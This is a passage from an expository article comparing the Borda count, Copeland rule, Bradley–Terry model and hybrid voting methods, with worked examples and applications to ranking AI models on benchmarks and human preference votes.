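In the example, the winner depends on how much more a first place is worth than a second. Suppose third place earns nothing. A has three first places, while B has two first places and three second places, so A beats B only when a first place is worth more than three second places. The steep scales that Fox and Bruyns tried on American ballots both end in 4, 2 and 1 points, and with those points A and B tie on 14.

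Equal differences in rank can reflect unequal differences in performance. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives a formula for this. On each question, Borda in effect replaces a competitor's result with the share of the field that did worse, then averages these shares. Suppose exam scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Improving from 50 to 55 moves a competitor past about 19% of the field, while improving from 70 to 75 moves it past less than 2%. Borda therefore rewards progress in the crowded middle far more than the same progress at either end.

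### When people vote on pairs

Much of the data about AI systems comes from votes in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Companies use these votes to train chatbots, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They fit a model that predicts which answer people will prefer, then train the chatbot to produce answers that this model scores highly. Public leaderboards such as LMArena collect the same kind of vote to rank AI models.

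The usual way to turn the votes into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each competitor a positive number called its strength, and assumes that

probability that A beats B = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed votes most likely. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when the votes cover all pairs equally, these strengths rank the competitors in the same order as their Borda scores. A competitor's Borda score here is its average share of the votes against the other competitors, with an indifferent vote counted as half for each side.

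This is because, at the best fit, the win shares that the model predicts for a competitor, added up over its opponents, must equal the shares it actually won. Add ½ to both totals, as if each competitor had also played itself and drawn. The predicted total is then the sum of a competitor's chances against every member of the field, including itself. This sum is the same function of strength for every competitor, and it rises with strength. Since the predicted and actual totals are equal, a stronger competitor also has a higher Borda score.

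The running example shows what the fit does when the assumption is wrong. Treat the five questions as five voters who each compare every pair. A won 60% of the votes against B and 60% against C, while B won 100% against C. With C's strength set to 1, the best fit gives A a strength of about 3.46 and B about 4.69.

| Pair | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
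| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

A's two shares add up to 120% in both columns, and B's add up to 140%, as the condition requires. But no set of strengths can reproduce all three records. The fit matches A's total by overstating A's chances against C and understating A's chances against B. As a result, it predicts that B will beat A, although A won that pair.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied votes that depend on something missing from the fitted model, such as who is voting. In their example, a chatbot helps students with college admissions and can mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80% of users are well off and find the information slightly annoying, which gives it a value of −1 to each of them, while its value to each of the other 20% is 10. The average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot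 should mention the grant. But users vote 80 to 20 against mentioning it, and a chatbot trained on those votes will learn to leave it out.

With two options, any rule that counts the votes equally gives this answer, not just Borda. An experiment with made-up data shows what happens with many options. Each option is a number a between 0 and 1. Its usefulness is a if a is below 0.8, and otherwise is equally likely to be 2a or 0, so its average usefulness is always a. Option 1 is therefore the best on average. But it beats everything half the time and nearly nothing the other half, so its Borda score is 0.55, the same as that of option 0.45. The option just below 0.8 scores about 0.9. When Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a preference model to votes from this setup, the learned values followed the Borda scores closely and differed from the averages.

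They also proved that if the disagreements between voters are independent and spread in the same way around every option, the fitted order matches the order by average usefulness, apart from some unusual distributions. But no method that uses only the winner of each comparison can always recover the averages, because the votes don't show how strongly anyone preferred the winner. Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that ranking by averages can let a small group with extreme preferences decide the outcome.

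### When the pairs are uneven

The theorem assumes that every pair of competitors has the same number of votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) state more broadly in *Leaderboard Hacking* that Bradley–Terry rankings reduce to the Borda count, and they apply this to LMArena, which fits a Bradley–Terry model and rescales the strengths to look like chess ratings. Votes on a live leaderboard are unlikely to be even, because models join at different times. Fleisig and colleagues mention earlier criticism that LMArena sampled its models unevenly, though the extent of the problem is disputed. So the Borda count is a good guide to how such a leaderboard behaves, but it won't give exactly the same order.

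The Bradley–Terry model is most useful when some pairs of competitors have met more often than others. If one competitor has faced mostly strong opponents and another mostly weak ones, their raw win rates are not comparable, and the model corrects for the difference. No correction is needed when every pair has met equally often.

Ties can make the numbers uneven even when every competitor has answered every question. The standard Bradley–Terry model has no place for a tie, so a common practice is to drop tied comparisons. Hariri and colleagues constructed a test with three competitors and eight questions, marked right or wrong, on which this changes the winner:

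| Questions | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 4–6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7–8 | wrong | right | right |
| Total right | 6 | 5 | 2 |

P has the most right answers and beats both of the others head to head. Its Borda score is 10.5, against 9 for Q and 4.5 for R. But after dropping the ties, the pairs have very different numbers of comparisons left:

| Pair | Record | Ties dropped |
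|---|---|---|
| P against Q | 3–2 | 3 |
| P against R | 6–2 | 0 |
| Q against R | 3–0 | 5 |

With R's strength set to 1, the best fit gives Q about 4.60 and P about 4.47, so Q comes first. This happens because Q never loses to R. Q got questions 1 to 3 wrong, but R did too, so those failures don't count against Q in that comparison. P got questions 7 and 8 wrong while Q and R both got them right, so each failure gives P two losses. If we instead count each tie as half a win for both sides, every pair has eight comparisons, so the theorem applies again and P comes first.

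More data of the same kind doesn't remove the disagreement, because repeating the eight questions a thousand times multiplies every count by a thousand and leaves both orders unchanged. Hariri and colleagues also checked by computer that no smaller example exists for three competitors with one attempt each. Of the 6,434 possible tests with seven questions or fewer, 1,506 put the competitors in a strict order by accuracy and have a well-defined Bradley–Terry fit, and the two orders agree on all 1,506.

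The effect also appeared, mildly, in their real data. Using all 80 attempts at each problem, the Bradley–Terry fit without ties reproduced the accuracy order of the 20 models exactly on only one of the four sets of olympiad problems. Davidson's version, which gives ties their own probability, reproduced it on all four. On the other three sets, the fit without ties still had a Kendall's τ of at least 0.85 with the accuracy order.

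## Counting Copeland wins, and what they reward

The Copeland rule starts from the same margins as the Borda count but keeps only their signs. For each competitor, write +1 for every opponent it has a positive margin over, −1 for every opponent it has a negative margin against, and 0 where the margin is zero. Then add these up:

Copeland score = sum over the L − 1 opponents of the sign of the margin

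The margins in the five-question example give these scores:

| Competitor | Margin over A | Margin over B | Margin over C | Sum of margins | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 = +2 |
| B | −1 | – | 5 | 4 | −1 + 1 = 0 |
| C | −1 | −5 | – | −6 | −1 − 1 = −2 |

A comes first under Copeland, whereas B came first under Borda. Copeland scores always add up to zero, because each pair gives +1 to one competitor and −1 to the other, or 0 to both.

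The Borda count ranks competitors by the sum of their margins. The Copeland rule replaces each margin in that sum with its sign. B's margin of 5 over C therefore counts as 1, which leaves B with one win and one loss.

### Drawn pairs

Another way to write the Copeland score gives one point for each opponent beaten and half a point for each drawn pair. A competitor's wins, draws and losses add up to L − 1, so

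wins − losses = 2 × (wins + ½ × draws) − (L − 1)

and the two versions always give the same order. The English Football League ranked its clubs this way from its first season in 1888–89, with the numbers doubled to two points for a win and one for a draw.

Two competitors draw when each beats the other on the same number of questions. If no individual question is tied, this can happen only if the number of questions is even.

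Some versions of the rule give a drawn pair a different value, which theorists usually write as α. Llull's clerk put a dot beside both names, so α was 1. Counting only the wins makes α 0. Football leagues today mostly give three points for a win and one for a draw, which makes α one third. The choice can change the winner, as in this table of four competitors and four questions:

| Position | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
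|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | X | X | Y | W |
| Second | W | W | Z | Y |
| Third | Y | Y | X | Z |
| Fourth | Z | Z | W | X |

W beats both Y and Z 3–1 but loses to X 3–1. X draws 2–2 with both Y and Z, and Y beats Z on all four questions.

| Competitor | Wins | Draws | α = 0 | α = 1/3 | α = 1/2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| X | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1⅔ | 2 | 3 |
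| Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1⅓ | 1½ | 2 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0 | ⅓ | ½ | 1 |

W wins if a draw is worth less than half a win, and X wins if it is worth more. At one half, they share first place. A low α favours competitors that win some pairs and lose others, while a high α favours those that are hard to beat. One half is the only value of α at which every pair contributes the same total, one point, whether or not it is drawn. A program that reports "number of opponents beaten" sets α to 0, perhaps without anyone having chosen that value.

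### A narrow win counts in full

Beating an opponent on 51 of 100 questions counts as much as beating it on all 100. So a competitor can't move up the Copeland ranking through large margins over weak opponents, as B did against C in the Borda count.

It also means that a bare majority of the questions is enough to win. In the earlier example with 20 competitors and 20 questions, a specialist that always comes first or last needed 19 first places under Borda to overtake a competitor that always came second. Under Copeland it needs only 11, because it then beats every opponent on 11 questions. It gets the maximum score of 19 even though it comes last on the other nine.

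The drawback is that small changes matter a lot when a pair is close. Suppose A and B had changed places on question 1 of the five-question example. B would then beat A by 3–2, and the Copeland scores would be +2 for B and 0 for A instead of the reverse. This single swap between neighbours moves both Copeland scores by two points on a scale from −2 to +2, but it moves each Borda score by only one point on a scale from 0 to 10. If one question decides several pairs at once, a competitor that goes from last to first on it can gain two points from each of those pairs.

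Luck also affects close pairs the most. If two equally good competitors face 100 questions, with no ties on any question, one of them leads by 51–49 or more 92% of the time, and Copeland gives that leader a full win.

An examiner can limit this by treating a pair as drawn unless the lead is larger than chance would easily produce. Suppose that in the five-question example only a 5–0 result counts as a win. B's win over C is then the only one, so B comes first with +1, ahead of A with 0 and C with −1. But the examiner has to choose the cut-off, and two pairs with similar leads are still scored quite differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. The value of a draw also matters more when many pairs are drawn.

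### Shared places

If no pairs are tied, a Copeland score can take only L values, from −(L − 1) to L − 1 in steps of two. With 20 competitors, that is 20 values, while a Borda score over 100 questions can take 1,901.

Twenty competitors can all have different Copeland scores only if their scores take every value from 0 to 19. The top competitor then beats all 19 others, the next beats everyone except the top one, and so on down to the last, which beats nobody. A majority cycle anywhere in the field breaks this pattern, so at least two competitors must have the same score.

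When the only three competitors form a cycle, each has one win and one loss, so all three score 0 regardless of the size of the margins. More questions of the same kind do not break the tie, because they make the margins larger without changing who wins each pair.

With three or four competitors and no drawn pairs, Copeland picks a sole winner only when there is a Condorcet winner. Four competitors form six pairs. If no competitor wins all three of its pairs, a sole leader would have two wins and the others at most one each, which makes at most five wins in total. With five competitors, Copeland can pick a sole winner even when there is no Condorcet winner. Brandt, Brill and Harrenstein, in *Tournament Solutions*, give an example in which the leader has three wins, three others have two each and the last has one.

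Ryvkin and Ortmann (2004), in *The Predictive Power of Noisy Round-Robin Tournaments*, calculated each player's chance of being among the top scorers when every pair plays one match and every match is a coin toss. The chance is 1/2 with three players and 13/32 with four. If there were always a single winner, the chances would be 1/3 and 1/4. They are higher because players share first place in a quarter of the three-player tournaments and half of the four-player ones.

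Margins that come from rankings produce cycles less often than coin tosses do, because no single ranking contains a cycle. If all six orders of three competitors are equally likely on each of many questions, a cycle appears about 9% of the time, compared with 25% when a coin toss decides each pair.

### Breaking the ties

Adding a fourth competitor, D, to the five-question example produces shared places at both ends of the ranking:

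| Position | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | A | D | B | B |
| Second | B | B | A | C | C |
| Third | C | C | B | D | D |
| Fourth | D | D | C | A | A |

A still beats B and C by 3–2, but it loses to D by 3–2. B beats C by 5–0 and D by 4–1, and C beats D by 4–1. A and B therefore share first place, and C and D share third.

The simplest tie-break is the head-to-head result between the tied competitors, which puts A above B and C above D. It fails when three or more tied competitors beat one another in a cycle.

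Another option is the Borda score. A third is *second-order Copeland*, which adds up the Copeland scores of the opponents that a competitor beat, so that a win over a strong opponent counts for more. These two disagree here about both ties:

| Competitor | Beats | Copeland score | Second-order score | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | +1 | 1 − 1 = 0 | 8 |
| B | C, D | +1 | −1 − 1 = −2 | 11 |
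| C | D | −1 | −1 | 6 |
| D | A | −1 | 1 | 5 |

Unlike the Copeland count, the Borda score reflects the size of the margins, including B's sweep of C. The tie-break therefore picks B, although A beats B head to head. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin have proposed this combination for elections, and figure skating used it for a time under the name "one-by-one". It usually produces a single winner because Borda scores can take many values, but the Borda scores can also tie, as with W and X above, who have 7 points each.

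Second-order Copeland picks A, because A beat the other leader. It also puts D above C because D's only win was against A, even though C was ahead of D on four of the five questions. Organisers of chess tournaments use a similar rule, the Sonneborn–Berger score, which also adds half the scores of the opponents a player drew with.

Second-order Copeland still uses only the sign of each pairwise result, so a 3–2 win over a strong opponent counts as much as a 5–0 win. But it also makes a competitor's score depend on results between other pairs. If D had beaten C, C's Copeland score would be −3 and D's would be +1. A's second-order score would then be 1 − 3 = −2 and B's would be −3 + 1 = −2, so A would lose its advantage over B even though neither one's results had changed. Second-order Copeland also can't break the tie in a three-way cycle with no other competitors, because each competitor beat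 one opponent with a score of 0.

The step can be repeated, using each round's scores to calculate the next. If the scores start as win counts, this leads to what Brandt and colleagues describe as the Kendall–Wei method. In the example, it gives the order A, B, D, C.

### What the rule guarantees

The Copeland rule always ranks a Condorcet winner first if there is one, because that competitor wins all L − 1 of its pairs and every other competitor loses at least one. By the same reasoning, a competitor that loses to every other always comes last.

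The guarantee extends to any group of g competitors in which every member beats everyone outside the group. Each member has at least L − g wins, while an outsider can beat only other outsiders and so has at most L − g − 1. The whole group therefore finishes above everyone else, whatever the results within it.

When no pair is drawn, the Copeland winner also beats every rival either directly or by beating someone who beats that rival. Otherwise, some rival would have beaten both the winner and everyone the winner beat, and so would have more wins than the winner. In the example with four competitors, A lost to D, but A beat B and B beat D.

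The Borda winner can fail this test. In the original example with three competitors, B wins under Borda but loses to A, and the only competitor B beats, C, also loses to A. The Copeland winner can also fail it when some pairs are drawn. If draws are worth nothing, W is the only winner in the earlier table, but X beat W, and neither Y nor Z, the two that W beat, has beaten X.

If no pairs are drawn, the Copeland winner is also the competitor that needs the fewest pair results reversed to become a Condorcet winner, one that beats everyone, as Brandt and colleagues point out. Reversing a 100–0 result counts as one change, the same as reversing a 51–49 result, whereas the swap count that describes the Borda winner includes every step on every question.

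In *Ordering by Weighted Number of Wins Gives a Good Ranking*, Coppersmith, Fleischer and Rudra consider the whole order, not just the winner. They count an inconsistency whenever a higher-ranked player lost to a lower-ranked one. Finding the order with the fewest inconsistencies is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly for every large field. Ranking by number of wins is quick, and they prove that it never produces more than five times as many inconsistencies as the best order. In the example with four competitors, the best order is A, B, C, D, with one inconsistency. Breaking both ties the other way gives B, A, D, C, which has three.

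### Rubinstein's conditions

The economist Ariel Rubinstein gave the best-known argument for counting wins. He considered tournaments in which every pair plays once and every match has a winner. In 1980 he proved that ranking players by their number of wins is the only method that meets three conditions:

- The ranking does not depend on the players' names.
- If a player ranks level with another or higher, and one of its losses becomes a win, it then ranks strictly higher.
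- The order of two players does not depend on matches that involve neither of them.

The third condition is weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, which would let the ranking of two players depend only on the results between them. The third condition also allows their results against everyone else to count. Second-order Copeland breaks it, because the result between C and D affected whether A ranked above B. Counting wins is the only method that meets all three conditions, so any other method that uses only match results to separate players with equal numbers of wins must also break at least one.

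The theorem assumes that only the winner of each match is known. A table of questions also contains the margins, and the theorem gives no reason to ignore them. It therefore supports Copeland over methods that use the same list of wins, such as Kendall–Wei, but gives little basis for choosing between Copeland and Borda. The theorem also leaves out draws. Ryvkin and Ortmann, who rely on Rubinstein's result, excluded draws from their model because they found no consistent way of scoring them in the literature.

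*Rankings from Round-Robin Tournaments* gives a more statistical defence of ranking by number of victories, in reply to a 1983 article by Stephen Goddard that objected to it. The paper describes a general class of models of competition that produce exactly this ranking. The Bradley–Terry model also produces it when every pair has met equally often.

### Saari and Merlin's results

The most detailed study of the rule is a pair of papers by Donald Saari and Vincent Merlin, who treat sets of ballots as points in a geometric space. In *The Copeland method*, Saari and Merlin (1996) worked out every way the Copeland ranking can relate to rankings from positional methods, which give points for places as Borda does, and every way it can change as candidates enter or leave.

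The sequel, *Copeland Method II* (Merlin and Saari, 1997), covers manipulation and monotonicity, among other properties. A rule is monotonic if improving a winner's position on some ballots, and changing nothing else, can never make it lose. Copeland is monotonic because moving the winner up can only improve its head-to-head results and cannot raise any other competitor's score.

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that when three or more candidates can win, every rule that always picks a single winner, except a dictatorship, sometimes rewards a voter for misreporting their preferences. *Copeland Method II* shows that Copeland reduces this problem when there are three candidates.

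The case of three candidates and no drawn pairs shows one reason for this. A sole winner must then have beaten both of the others. Suppose W is the sole winner and a voter prefers X to W. That voter has already ranked X above W, so no change to the ballot can help X beat W, and X cannot become the sole winner. At most, the voter can create a cycle, which produces a three-way tie. Whether that helps the voter depends on the tie-break.

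### "Copeland counting"

Some papers in statistics and machine learning use the name "Copeland counting" for ranking competitors by the total number of individual comparisons they won. If each question has one comparison for every pair, that total is the Borda score. In the five-question example, A won six comparisons, B won seven and C won two, so "Copeland counting" puts B first, although the Copeland rule puts A first.

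The name probably comes from tournaments in which each pair meets only once, so every margin is 1 or −1 and the two totals are the same. The totals can differ when pairs meet more than once. A reader can tell which rule a paper uses by checking whether a 5–0 record adds five or one to the total.

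## When the two rules name different winners

In the five-question example, the Borda count puts B first, with 7 points to A's 6. The Copeland rule puts A first, with two wins to B's one, and A also ranks first on three of the five questions. The rules disagree only because of where C ranks. A is one place ahead of B on questions 1 to 3, but B is two places ahead of A on questions 4 and 5, because C comes between them.

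| What counts | For A | For B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on which it leads the other | 3 | 2 |
| Places by which it leads, added up | 3 | 4 |

Copeland compares two competitors by counting the questions on which each ranks above the other, while Borda also counts how many places apart they are. Siding with Borda here means treating a lead of two places as stronger evidence than a lead of one. Without C in the table, both rules would choose A.

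That belief comes close to requiring Borda. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) studies rules where the order of two candidates may depend only on which of them each ballot ranks higher and how many others it places between them. With more than three candidates, any such rule that treats all voters alike and all candidates alike can depend only on the Borda scores. So a rule that gave a two-place lead more weight than a one-place lead, but less than double, would break one of these conditions.

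### Condorcet's objection

The usual complaint against Borda is that it can pass over a candidate whom most voters put first. *Approximating Condorcet Ordering for Vector-valued Mathematical Morphology* (2025), a paper on image processing, makes this complaint with an example of the same size as ours, five voters and three candidates. Condorcet's own example is harder to answer. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, reproduces it:

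| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Peter | Paul | Jack |
| 1 | Peter | Jack | Paul |
| 29 | Paul | Peter | Jack |
| 10 | Paul | Jack | Peter |
| 10 | Jack | Peter | Paul |
| 1 | Jack | Paul | Peter |

Peter beats Paul 41–40 and Jack 60–21, so he is the Condorcet winner. Paul beats Jack by more, 69–12, which gives Paul 109 Borda points to Peter's 101.

A steep enough scale of points puts A back on top in the five-question example, but Paul, not Peter, wins under every scale that gives more for first place than for second. Peter has 31 first places and 39 second places, Paul has 39 first places and 31 second places, and each has 11 last places.

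Condorcet thought that Borda's points mix up two kinds of vote, those that compare Peter with Paul and those that compare either of them with Jack. He complained that the method "takes into account elements which should be ignored".

A defender of Borda can reply that results against Jack are also evidence about how Peter and Paul compare. Football leagues rank clubs on all their matches, not just the ones they played against each other. Peter beats Paul by one vote, but nine more voters rank Paul above Jack than rank Peter above Jack. The disagreement is about how much indirect evidence should count against direct evidence, and Condorcet thought it should not count at all.

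In an election, another reason to choose Peter is that a majority prefers him to Paul and could vote to replace Paul if he took office. This argument carries little weight when an examiner ranks competitors, because an exam has no voters who could replace the winner.

### Saari's cancellation argument

The mathematician Donald Saari defends Borda by arguing that certain groups of rankings should cancel out. Two opposite rankings, such as C, A, B and B, A, C, should cancel because each competitor beats every other once and loses to it once. He argues that the three rankings of a majority cycle should cancel too, because A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B together put every competitor first once, second once and third once.

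To apply this to the five-question example, we add two copies of the opposite pair C, A, B and B, A, C, which leaves every margin unchanged. The resulting nine rankings contain two complete cycles, which we remove.

| Ranking | Original | With opposite pairs added | After removing two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 2 | 2 |

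In the three remaining rankings, B beats A 2–1, and A and B each beat C 3–0, so both rules choose B. On Saari's account, A's lead over B came only from the cyclic part, since A is ahead of B in two of the three rankings in a cycle.

The Borda order stays the same throughout, because an opposite pair or a complete cycle adds the same number of points to every competitor. Adding an opposite pair doesn't change the Copeland order, but adding a cycle can. If competitors are ranked by first places, adding a cycle doesn't change the order but adding an opposite pair can, because the pair above gives one first place each to B and C and none to A.

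The weak point in Saari's symmetry argument is that a cycle is balanced among three competitors but not between any two of them. Someone choosing only between A and B has no obvious reason to discard A's 2–1 record over B in each cycle. The argument is more persuasive if all three are serious contenders, but in the example C loses to B on every question.

The nine rankings also show a problem with Copeland. It puts B first on the three rankings that remain after the cancelling and ties all three competitors on the six cyclic ones, so B is a winner in both groups. But on all nine together, A beats both B and C by 5–4 and comes first. Copeland therefore lacks what Lanctot and colleagues call *population consistency*, which requires that if two separate groups of voters agree on a winner, merging the groups does not change it. Borda always has this property.

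### Which winner is the better guess?

Condorcet thought that one option was really the best and that voters were trying, with some errors, to identify it, so he saw voting as more than a way to settle differences of taste. This view fits exams better than most elections.

Young works out what follows. Suppose there is a true order, and each question puts any given pair the right way round with probability p, which is more than one half, independently of the other pairs and questions. (Independent judgments on three pairs can form a cycle within one question, which no ranking contains. Excluding those cases doesn't favour any true order over another.)

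The *support* for an order is the number of times a question ranks a pair of competitors the same way the order does. In the five-question example, the order A, B, C has a support of 11, because three questions put A above B, three put A above C and five put B above C.

| Possible true order | Support |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 11 |
| B, A, C | 10 |
| B, C, A | 9 |
| A, C, B | 6 |
| C, A, B | 5 |
| C, B, A | 4 |

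If a given order is the true one, the probability of seeing these five rankings is proportional to r raised to the power of that order's support, where r = p/(1 − p). So A, B, C is the most likely order whatever p is, and it is also the Copeland order. The two orders match whenever there is no majority cycle and no drawn pair, because both then follow every majority.

The top competitor in the most likely order is not always the one most likely to be best. If all six orders were equally likely beforehand, A's chance of being best is proportional to r¹¹ + r⁶, with one term for each order that starts with A. B's chance is proportional to r¹⁰ + r⁹.

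| Chance that a question gets a pair right | A is best | B is best | C is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 40% | 44% | 16% |
| 60% | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| 70% | 62% | 37% | 1% |

B is the better guess when p is below about 59.4%, and A is better above that. When p is close to one half, r is close to 1, and its powers grow almost linearly. Each competitor's chance then depends on the total support for the orders it heads, which is 17 for A, 19 for B and 9 for C. Each total is 5 more than twice the competitor's Borda score, so the Borda winner, B, has the highest chance. When p is high, the single best-supported order, which A heads, outweighs all the others.

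This result is from *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), in which Young corrected Condorcet's claim that the majority candidate is always the best estimate. At the other extreme, when p is close to 1, the best guess is the competitor whose worst head-to-head result is the least bad, which is always the Condorcet winner if there is one.

Borda does better over a smaller range of p as the number of questions grows. With 50 questions in the same proportions as the five, B is the better guess only if p is below about 51%.

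Young's analysis supports Copeland only when the pairwise majorities don't form a cycle. In one of Condorcet's examples, with 60 voters, *a* beats *b* 33–27, *b* beats *c* 42–18 and *c* beats *a* 35–25, so Copeland ties all three. The order *b*, *c*, *a* has the most pairwise votes in its favor, 104, and overrides only the narrowest majority. Young recommends choosing the order with the most pairwise votes, a method now known as Kemeny–Young, over both Borda and Copeland.

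The most doubtful assumption is that p is the same for every pair. In the election of Peter, Paul and Jack, one pair split 41–40 and another 69–12, which is almost impossible if voters were equally reliable on both. Competitors far apart in the true order are probably easier to tell apart. Suppose questions rank neighbours correctly 60% of the time and competitors two places apart correctly 70% of the time. The order B, A, C then becomes 1.6 times as likely as A, B, C, because a 5–0 record fits a pair that is far apart better than a pair of neighbours. The most likely order now starts with the Borda winner. *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities* develops a rule of this kind. It doesn't always put the Condorcet winner first, and its ranking can change with the assumed probabilities.

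The competitors may also have no true order. If questions 4 and 5 test a different skill from the other three, A's last places are not mistakes. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* considers alternatives that differ in several qualities, so the true comparisons between them can form a cycle. No amount of data will then settle whether A or B is better overall, and the choice depends on what the ranking is for.

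### How often they disagree

Voting theorists measure part of this disagreement with *Condorcet efficiency*, the chance that a rule elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. Copeland's efficiency is 100% by construction. Borda's depends on how voters rank the competitors, which theorists mostly model in one of two ways. In *impartial culture*, each voter picks one of the possible rankings at random. In *impartial anonymous culture*, every way of dividing the voters among the rankings is equally likely, so lopsided electorates are more common than in impartial culture.

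With three candidates and very many voters, Borda's efficiency is 90.1% under impartial culture. Under the anonymous model it is 41/45, or 91.1%, according to *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012), which also gives figures for other ways of awarding points:

| Rule, under the anonymous model | Condorcet efficiency |
|---|---|
| Most first places | 88.1% |
| Borda | 91.1% |
| Fewest last places | 63.0% |
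| Best possible scale of points | 92.5% |

When voters choose independently, no scale of points picks the Condorcet winner more often than Borda. Cervone, Gehrlein and Zwicker proved in *Which Scoring Rule Maximizes Condorcet Efficiency?* that a different scale is best under the anonymous model, but it gains little more than a percentage point over Borda.

Vandercruyssen (1999), in *Analysis of voting procedures in one-seat elections*, simulated 16 rules and put Borda's Condorcet efficiency at about 85%. He also measured how often each rule picks the Borda winner. Condorcet efficiency measures how often a rule agrees with the Condorcet winner, not how good the rule is.

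Simulations that use the impartial culture model, in which voters rank candidates at random, probably overstate how often the two rules disagree. The candidates in this model are all equally popular, so majorities tend to be narrow. In the American elections that Fox and Bruyns recounted, the Borda count with tie-averaging failed to elect the Condorcet winner only 3.1% of the time.

Burka, Puppe and colleagues, in *And the winner is ... Chevalier de Borda*, trained small neural networks on sets of ballots that had a Condorcet winner, with that winner as the correct answer, then tested them on new ballots. With five candidates and seven voters, the networks chose a Borda winner 97% of the time and a Copeland winner 89% of the time. The gap may have more to do with small networks than with voting, because the networks received each voter's pairwise preferences, and a small network can add up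 inputs more easily than it can find the majority in each of ten pairwise contests and count the wins.

### A comparison on AI models

In the broadest comparison on real test results, introduced in the first section, Hariri and colleagues ranked 20 AI models with 72 methods. The table gives each method's average Kendall's τ with the other methods, using all 80 attempts at each problem.

| Problem set | Accuracy | Borda | Copeland |
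|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 0.941 | 0.918 | 0.911 |
| BrUMO'25 | 0.954 | 0.940 | 0.938 |
| All four sets pooled | 0.962 | 0.956 | 0.960 |

AIME is an American invitational contest, and BrUMO is Brown University's contest. On the other two sets, AIME'25 and HMMT'25, neither rule ranked in the top ten or bottom five groups of methods, so their averages were between 0.84 and 0.92.

Twenty models form 190 pairs. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.918 means that two rankings order about 8 of them differently, and 0.940 means about 6. So on these problems, the choice between Borda and Copeland had very little effect on how much a ranking differed from the others.

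A method's average agreement with the others is largely agreement with accuracy, because between 19 and 34 of the methods, depending on the set, reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. The table also doesn't show how often Borda and Copeland agreed with each other, since two rules can have the same average while disagreeing with the other methods on different pairs. On the pooled problems, Copeland had the same average as ranked pairs and Schulze, two more elaborate methods that differ from it mainly in how they resolve cycles. This suggests that cycles had little effect on the ranking from 120 problems.

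*Vote'n'Rank* had earlier argued for using voting rules instead of average scores on language benchmarks. It also showed how to work out the conditions under which a given system would win.

In a pentathlon invented by Lanctot and colleagues, competitor C beats both A and B head to head, but A beats B by a larger margin than C does. The larger margin exactly offsets C's win over A, so Borda ties A and C for first. Elo, the chess rating system, also gives them the same rating. Lanctot and colleagues don't declare either answer correct. They argue that an evaluator who cares most about head-to-head results should use a rule that ranks C first, and one who cares most about population consistency should use Borda or another points rule.

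They prefer *maximal lotteries*, which has both properties because it can divide first place. It treats the margins as payoffs in a game where two players each name a competitor, and gives each competitor the probability with which a player should name it. A Condorcet winner gets a probability of 1, so A wins outright in the five-question example. In the three-question cycle from the first section, each competitor gets a third. To produce a full ranking, they remove every competitor with a positive probability and repeat the process on the rest. The drawback is that competitors in a cycle share a place, which may be accurate but won't help someone who has to pick one.

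### Hybrid rules

Several methods use Borda scores but always elect the Condorcet winner when there is one.

- **Black's rule** elects the Condorcet winner if there is one, and the Borda winner otherwise.
- **Nanson's method**, from 1882, removes everyone whose Borda score is at or below the average, recalculates the scores as if they had never entered, and repeats.
- **Baldwin's method** removes only the competitor with the lowest Borda score each time.

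In the five-question example, A, B and C have Borda scores of 6, 7 and 2, and the average is 5. Nanson's and Baldwin's methods both remove C, after which A beats B by 3 points to 2. A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above the average, so neither method can eliminate it. The University of Melbourne used Nanson's method until 1983, and in 2022 Edward Foley and Eric Maskin proposed a method similar to Baldwin's for American elections.

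The hybrids give up one of Borda's attractions, population consistency. All three choose B on the three rankings left over from Saari's cancellation and tie everyone on the six cyclic ones, but choose A on all nine. They can't avoid such failures, because every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner breaks population consistency on some sets of rankings. Brandt discusses this result of Young's in *Voting Among Three Candidates* under the name "reinforcement".

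Baldwin's method can also punish a competitor for doing better. In this example with eleven questions, the only change is that A moves up from second to first on two of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions ranked A, B, C | 3 | 5 |
| Questions ranked B, A, C | 2 | 0 |
| Questions ranked B, C, A | 2 | 2 |
| Questions ranked C, A, B | 4 | 4 |
| Borda scores of A, B and C | 12, 11, 10 | 14, 9, 10 |
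| Removed first | C | B |
| Final pair | A beats B 7–4 | C beats A 6–5 |

A improves but loses first place, because its gain causes B, whom it could beat, to be eliminated instead of C, whom it couldn't. Nanson's method can fail in the same way in other examples. Black's rule avoids this failure, since moving the winner up never helps anyone else. But it switches abruptly from one principle to another when the result between one close pair flips, and it names only a winner, so an examiner who wants a full ranking has to decide how to order the rest.

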